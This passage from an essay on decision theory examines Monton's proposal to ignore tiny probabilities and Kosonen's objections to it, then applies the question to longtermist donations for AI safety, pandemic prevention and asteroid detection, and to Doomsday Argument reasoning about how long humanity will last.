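One way to avoid the loss is resolute choice, which means making the best plan at the start and sticking to it. The woman plans to refuse the exchange, and if she wins, she refuses it. Resolute choice seems harmless here, but Kosonen has a case in which it isn't. Suppose you use tail discounting with a threshold of 1%. You have a 98% chance of receiving $1. Otherwise, you must choose between getting nothing and a coin flip that wins you $1 or loses you $1 million. Anyone who reaches that choice should refuse the flip. But if you plan to accept it, your overall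 chance of losing $1 million is only 1%, so you ignore it, and the plan looks better because it raises your chance of getting $1 from 98% to 99%. A resolute person would then have to accept the flip, and the plan would look just as good if the possible loss were $1 billion.

Giving up resolute choice and letting your later self decide would be no better. If someone offered to lock in your choice of the flip beforehand, tail discounting would still require you to agree. I find this more troubling than the loss of ten cents, because the rule recommends a terrible choice even when nobody is trying to exploit you.

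Monton can reply that his opponents have a similar problem. As Kosonen notes, Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2021 that people with unbounded utilities violate versions of Independence that apply to infinitely many options, which makes them vulnerable to money pumps too. But those pumps depend on infinitely many possibilities, unlike the one above, which requires only a ticket and a dealer.

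### Uncertain evidence and known chances

Monton gives two reasons for ignoring small probabilities. One is that we live only once, so we should avoid choices that will very probably make our lives go badly. The other is that our estimates of tiny probabilities are "amorphous", in that we can't consider all the remote possibilities or give them precise probabilities. He adds that we should prefer not to base a life-changing decision on estimates so delicate that a tiny adjustment to them would reverse the decision.

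In an essay for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, Clatterbuck defends only the second reason. She distinguishes objective chances from subjective credences, which reflect our uncertainty about what the world is like. At a well-run casino, the chance that a roulette wheel lands on red is 18 in 38, or about 47%. Suppose you visit an unfamiliar casino and think it equally likely that the wheel is fair or that it always lands on black. Your credence in red is then about 24%, although the objective chance is either about 47% or zero.

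Evidence can be too coarse to tell two credences apart. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. The problem is much worse for very small credences. Suppose a mugger offers you $1 billion for your wallet, and you think there is a 1 in a billion chance that he will pay. A second mugger then offers $2 billion, but only if you refuse the first. If the chance of getting the second reward is greater than 1 in 2 billion, you should refuse the first offer. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether it is, so Clatterbuck thinks you may treat both chances as zero.

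We can put the threshold at the point where our evidence stops distinguishing between small probabilities, which gives a reason for its location. It also means that the principles of rational choice don't suddenly change at the threshold. Maximizing expected utility may still be the right goal below that point, but we can't tell which option achieves it.

But imprecise evidence doesn't always justify choosing zero. If the chance of a disaster is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, and a cheap precaution would prevent it, Clatterbuck admits that ignoring the danger seems reckless. She suggests using a probability from the higher end of the range when underestimating the risk would be much worse than overestimating it. Ignoring small credences makes more sense when there are many remote possibilities on both sides. Monton also allows an exception when a donor will lose a large sum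 unless she spends it quickly. The donor may then act on amorphous probabilities, because that is probably better than doing nothing.

Clatterbuck's defence applies to Pascal's mugging but not to the St. Petersburg game, where we know that the chance of fifty tails in a row is exactly 1 in 2^50. She leaves open whether we should ignore objective chances that small, but Monton bases his threshold on what he would pay to play this game. If imprecise evidence is the reason for ignoring small probabilities, the threshold should depend on how much we know about each question, and for most questions our estimates become imprecise at probabilities much larger than 1 in 2 quadrillion.

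## Human extinction: small reductions in risk and the Doomsday Argument

Longtermists believe that our effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when we choose what to do now. Their best-known argument is that, because so many people could live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction saves more lives in expectation than almost anything we could do for people alive today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give 10^14 future people as one of their more conservative estimates. As Kosonen reports, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a million lives. On their main estimate of 10^24 people, it would be worth as much as saving 10^16 lives.

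This looks a lot like Pascal's mugging. Kosonen retells a story by Dylan Balfour in which a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint of ale. The stranger says that a secret organization is about to release a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable, and that the brewery is developing a vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if humanity's whole future might depend on it, buying the pint may well have the higher expected utility.

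Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument may depend on fanaticism. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they count this among the most compelling objections to longtermism, though they also tentatively defend fanaticism. Monton's rule seems to give critics of longtermism an easy way to press the objection, but Kosonen considers several ways of using the rule to do so and argues that they all fail.

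### One donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or anything else that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of one happening in the next 100 years at 1 in 6, which is too high to ignore. But the chance that a particular person will prevent one is far smaller. Kosonen takes the example of Shivani, who has $10,000 to give away and could save about 2.5 lives by paying for mosquito nets. Kosonen then uses published estimates to work out what the money could do against three other threats.

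| Use of $10,000 | Chance of preventing a catastrophe this century | Future lives needed to beat mosquito nets | How long humanity must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The figure for AI assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, which Kosonen considers very conservative, and assumes that $1 billion of safety work would reduce that chance by 1%. Shivani's money buys a hundred-thousandth of this reduction. The last column gives humanity's expected lifespan, assuming 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years.

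The case for Shivani donating to AI safety doesn't depend on remote possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds, which a critic might say account for the future's great value and should be ignored. If humanity just stays on Earth for another 87,000 years, about 12 trillion more people will live. That is far more than she needs to justify donating to AI safety, though too few to justify donating to pandemic prevention or asteroid detection.

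Monton's own threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion excludes only the asteroid donation. On Kosonen's figures, even a ten-cent donation to AI safety would be above it. One of Monton's reasons for ignoring small probabilities is that we can't estimate them well, yet his threshold excludes the risk we understand best and includes the one whose odds are closest to guesswork. Astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids, whereas the figure for AI rests on a survey of experts and a guess about what research can achieve.

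With a higher threshold, such as 1 in a million, all three chances fall below it, but what Shivani should do still depends on the version of the rule. If she uses tail discounting, she ignores only the most extreme outcomes, and extinction probably isn't one of them. Kosonen argues that the future could well be better than extinction and could well be worse, because of human and animal suffering. Extinction is then somewhere in the middle of the ranking of outcomes, so any change in its probability counts in full, however small.

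If Shivani uses state discounting, she can divide the possibilities into three states: an AI catastrophe happens whatever she does, it happens unless she donates, or it doesn't happen whatever she does. The state in which her donation matters has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so she ignores it and buys mosquito nets.

This is what critics of longtermism want, but Kosonen sees no good reason to divide the possibilities in this way. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways. If Shivani treated each as a separate state, she might ignore them all, even if her total chance of preventing a catastrophe were high. And if she divides the states by comparing all her options at once, hearing about another charity could split a state she used to consider into two that are each improbable enough to ignore. She might then have to stop funding AI safety just because she had found another way to reduce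 the risk of extinction.

### Small contributions that add up

Ignoring one's own small contribution can be disastrous if everyone does it. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. Each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it, at a small cost. If enough of them are used, one will probably succeed. But each operator's chance of making a difference is below the threshold, so nobody tries and the asteroid hits.

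The operators can avoid this by considering what they could achieve together. But if Shivani does the same, she has to count everyone who might fund AI safety, and $1 billion would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. Kosonen concludes that the rule doesn't undermine longtermism in either case. If we should count the group's chance of preventing a catastrophe, that chance is large enough to matter. If we shouldn't, the rule is implausible because it lets the asteroid hit.

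This is a strong argument against anyone with a threshold like Monton's, but Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude even the billion-dollar programme. Kosonen acknowledges that counting the group also has a strange consequence: whether an operator on Earth should try to stop an asteroid could depend on how many aliens in distant galaxies face the same choice. But counting the group doesn't help Pascal's mugger, because he either has magical powers or doesn't, and the chance that he does is the same however many people pay him.

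Monton applies a similar idea to a single person. Kosonen reports that he thinks we should evaluate a person's similar choices over time together. Greaves and MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million chance of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives two replies. First, wearing a seatbelt is a tiny sacrifice, whereas a fanatic will make any sacrifice, however large. Second, a 500-mile drive consists of 500 one-mile drives, each with a risk of about 1 in 500 million. A driver who ignored risks that small, one mile at a time, would never wear a seatbelt, even though the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. She should therefore consider these choices together and choose a policy for all her driving.

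The essay extends this reasoning from one person's choices to everyone's donations, but a commenter objects that the cases differ. If I talk myself out of wearing a seatbelt today, I will probably do it again tomorrow, but my decision not to donate has little effect on what other people do. If the commenter is right, Monton can require seatbelts without requiring Shivani to fund AI safety. But he still needs an answer to the asteroid case, where the operators don't influence each other either.

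Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives more examples of risks we take seriously at about one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still carry a spare engine, and pilots rehearse for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote can also be below one in a million, yet voting isn't obviously foolish.

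These examples give more support to large safety programmes than to single donations. On Kosonen's figures, it would take $100 million to lower the risk from AI by one in a million. Lewis says that a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the same as Shivani's, "seems reasonably pascalian". He suggests that a risk can qualify if it reaches one in a million on some reasonable way of adding it up, but that again raises the question of whose choices we should count together.

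Monton's rule could matter more once the best projects have all the money they can use. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes a hypothetical researcher whose work would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20. If 10^24 people are still to come, this would save 10,000 lives in expectation. If the work cost $4,000, someone who maximizes expected utility would choose it over mosquito nets, which save about one life for that price. Someone who follows Monton's rule could value it at zero.

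### An undefined expected value

All these calculations assume that the future has an expected value, but Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that it may not. His simplest example is the Pasadena game, a variant of the St. Petersburg game in which good and bad prizes alternate. If the first head comes on flip n, the prize is 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, and we can get any total by reordering the terms. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes even a slight chance of it.

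Wilkinson doubts that this example alone should worry us, since perhaps we can know that nobody will ever play such a game. But he describes a model of the distant future that has the same effect. In it, life spreads to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually isolates them, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each settlement may die out or found new ones, and we don't know whether life there will be good or bad on average. Larger amounts of good or bad are less probable, but their probabilities fall too slowly to keep the expected value finite. The good outcomes contribute positive infinity and the bad ones negative infinity, so the total is undefined. If this model has any chance of being right, expected value theory can't rank mosquito nets against AI safety, or any option against any other.

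Wilkinson solves this by extending expected value theory so that it can compare such options. Tail discounting would also restore a finite answer, because it cuts off the extreme outcomes on both sides. This is a point in its favour, although the answer could depend heavily on where we put the threshold.

### The Doomsday Argument without birth rank

The value of preventing extinction also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie argued that we can learn something about how long it will last just from our place in human history. In his 2003 paper on their Doomsday Argument, Monton considers two hypotheses, one on which there will have been 200 billion humans in total and one on which there will have been 200 trillion. Suppose that after considering the dangers, you give the smaller number a probability of 0.05 and the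 larger one 0.95. You also know that you are the 60 billionth human.

The argument relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, here all humans who will ever live. The chance that a random human is the 60 billionth is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, so your birth rank is 1,000 times more likely if humanity ends early. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller number becomes

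(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98.

Your confidence that humanity will end early has gone from 5% to 98%.

One way to resist this is to adopt the Self-Indication Assumption, which says that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. The larger population has 1,000 times as many people, so your existence makes it 1,000 times more likely relative to the smaller one. Your birth rank then exactly cancels this increase, which returns you to 5%. The physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks was the first of several authors to give this reply.

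Nick Bostrom objects that the Self-Indication Assumption has absurd results when we don't know our birth rank. Suppose that in 2100 physicists have two equally likely theories of the universe. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. Before the physicists can run an experiment to decide between them, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them it is unnecessary, because his own existence makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Nobody in this example knows their birth rank, so nothing seems to cancel this shift in probability.

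Monton agrees that the philosopher is being unreasonable, but he argues that something does cancel it. The Doomsday Argument works with any property you know you have, not just birth rank, as long as the same number of people will have it on either hypothesis. Monton's example is being alone at a certain address on Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute in April 2002. He assumes that the number of people alive at that time is the same on both hypotheses, which differ only about the distant future. Exactly one person has this property, so the chance that a random human has it is again 1 in 200 billion or 1 in 200 trillion, and the result is again 0.98.

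The presumptuous philosopher can reason in the same way. Both theories must agree on the number of observers in his region of the universe, since a theory that got this wrong would be easy to refute. His being one of those observers makes the smaller theory a trillion times more likely, which cancels the support his existence gives the larger theory. The theories are equally likely again, so the physicists should run their experiment.

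In the Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument*, an annotated list of papers, Bostrom briefly replies that everybody finds themselves in some region or other, so if Monton were right, everybody would have a reason to favour the smaller theory. This would be a serious problem if Monton wanted us to end up favouring that theory, but on his view everybody's existence gives them an equally strong reason to favour the larger one. Bostrom himself holds that we can reject both the Self-Indication Assumption and the Doomsday Argument, a position Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) defend in the same issue of *The Philosophical Quarterly* as Monton's paper.

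Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argues that Monton relies on birth rank without saying so. If Monton knows that he would be on Main Street in 2002 on either hypothesis, he knows that he was born before any of the extra people who exist only if humanity lasts. So he knows that he is one of the first 200 billion humans, and Bradley thinks Monton's argument depends on this knowledge.

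The philosopher Andreas Mogensen agrees with Bradley about this, but in *Doomsday rings twice* he uses the point against the Doomsday Argument. Monton's reply seems to leave a gap, because if your place and time make early extinction more likely, and your birth rank then makes it more likely still, the Self-Indication Assumption can cancel only one of these effects. But if you can already infer from your place and time that you come before all the extra people, learning your exact birth rank does not make early extinction any more likely, so there is only one effect for the Self-Indication Assumption to cancel, and it does.

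### Gott's rule

The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a different doomsday argument in 1993. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of that stretch, 2.5% of the lifetime is past and 97.5% is to come, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. You can therefore be 95% confident that the thing will last another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, we should expect to last about another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

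Carter and Leslie's argument makes extinction seem closer than you thought, whatever probabilities you start with. Gott's rule replaces your starting probabilities, so it can also make a pessimist more hopeful. It gives humanity a 1 in 6 chance of surviving at least another million years.

In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) rejected the rule. They argued that its predictions are weaker than they seem, that Gott has no right to assume that humanity won't last forever, that some versions conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument is self-refuting. But in a note added to the paper in January 2005, Monton wrote that he now thought Gott was "mostly right". He said that when we have no other information, it is reasonable to use something's present age to predict how long it will last.

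Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend this new view with a story about a park full of geysers, in which you know nothing about geysers. One has been erupting for a few minutes and another for years. You would be surprised if the second stopped while you watched, but not if the first did.

They also show that the rule fits Bayesian reasoning after all. Before learning a geyser's age, you take the probability that its total lifetime is T to be proportional to 1/T. The chance of arriving at any particular moment of that lifetime is also proportional to 1/T, so once you know the age, the probability of each lifetime longer than that age is proportional to 1/T². If a geyser has been shooting for 10 minutes, the chance that it lasts more than x minutes in total is 10/x. This gives Gott's 95% range for the remaining time, about 15 seconds to 390 minutes.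 If the geyser is still shooting after another 10 minutes, ordinary updating gives 20/x, the same as applying the rule afresh.

Monton and Kierland think the best reason to start with 1/T is a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He showed that no other starting point gives the same predictions regardless of when you arrive and whether the sign next to the geyser counts in minutes or years. Starting with 1/T is sensible only if you know nothing about how long such things usually last. Nobody should conclude one minute after a wedding that the marriage has a 50% chance of ending within the next minute, because the guests came to see it begin and know something about marriages. Monton and Kierland therefore defend only Gott's core idea that, in many cases, an older thing will probably last longer. A couple who have been together for decades will probably outlast a couple who married last month,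 even if Gott's exact numbers are wrong for both.

Carlton Caves and Ken Olum object that even this core is mistaken. They argue that we are more likely to come across things that last a long time, and that this cancels whatever we learn from their age, much as the Self-Indication Assumption cancels the Doomsday Argument. Monton and Kierland answer that the starting probabilities can already describe the things that exist now, in which case no further correction is needed. This answer works for geysers, but Monton can less easily give it for humanity because he earlier defended the Self-Indication Assumption. He and Kierland leave that question open. Their version of the rule also gives us no reason to prefer Gott's numbers to estimates like Ord's, because we have information about asteroids, pandemics and AI.

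### The importance of living now

Mogensen connects doomsday reasoning with longtermism. Longtermists often say that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which humanity will be much safer. Their argument depends on the danger passing, because if the risk of extinction stayed at 15% per century, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving another 450 years, and there would be much less future to protect. But if the danger passes, people alive now are extraordinarily important, since they can affect whether later generations will exist.

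Mogensen finds this suspicious. Suppose 10 billion people live through the time of perils. If humanity dies out after 100 billion people in total, they are among the most important 10% of all humans. If it survives and reaches 100 trillion, they are in the top 0.01%. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be one of them if humanity dies out, so if you started with 5% confidence in early extinction, your confidence should again rise to 98%. Mogensen argues that the Self-Indication Assumption can't offset this increase, because taking your place and time into account has already cancelled its effect.

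His preferred solution is to believe that we have much less influence over the far future than we think. This would weaken the case for Shivani's donation. If her chance of preventing an AI catastrophe were a thousand times smaller than Kosonen's figure, AI safety would beat mosquito nets only if the future contained 25 trillion people, about twice as many as will live if humanity lasts another 87,000 years.

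However, Mogensen's point against the ordinary Doomsday Argument seems to defeat this one too. If you know that your place and time exist on both hypotheses, you already know that you are one of the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of those are unusually important, whether or not anyone comes after them. So you had a 10% chance of being one of them on either hypothesis, and learning that you are one doesn't make early extinction more likely.
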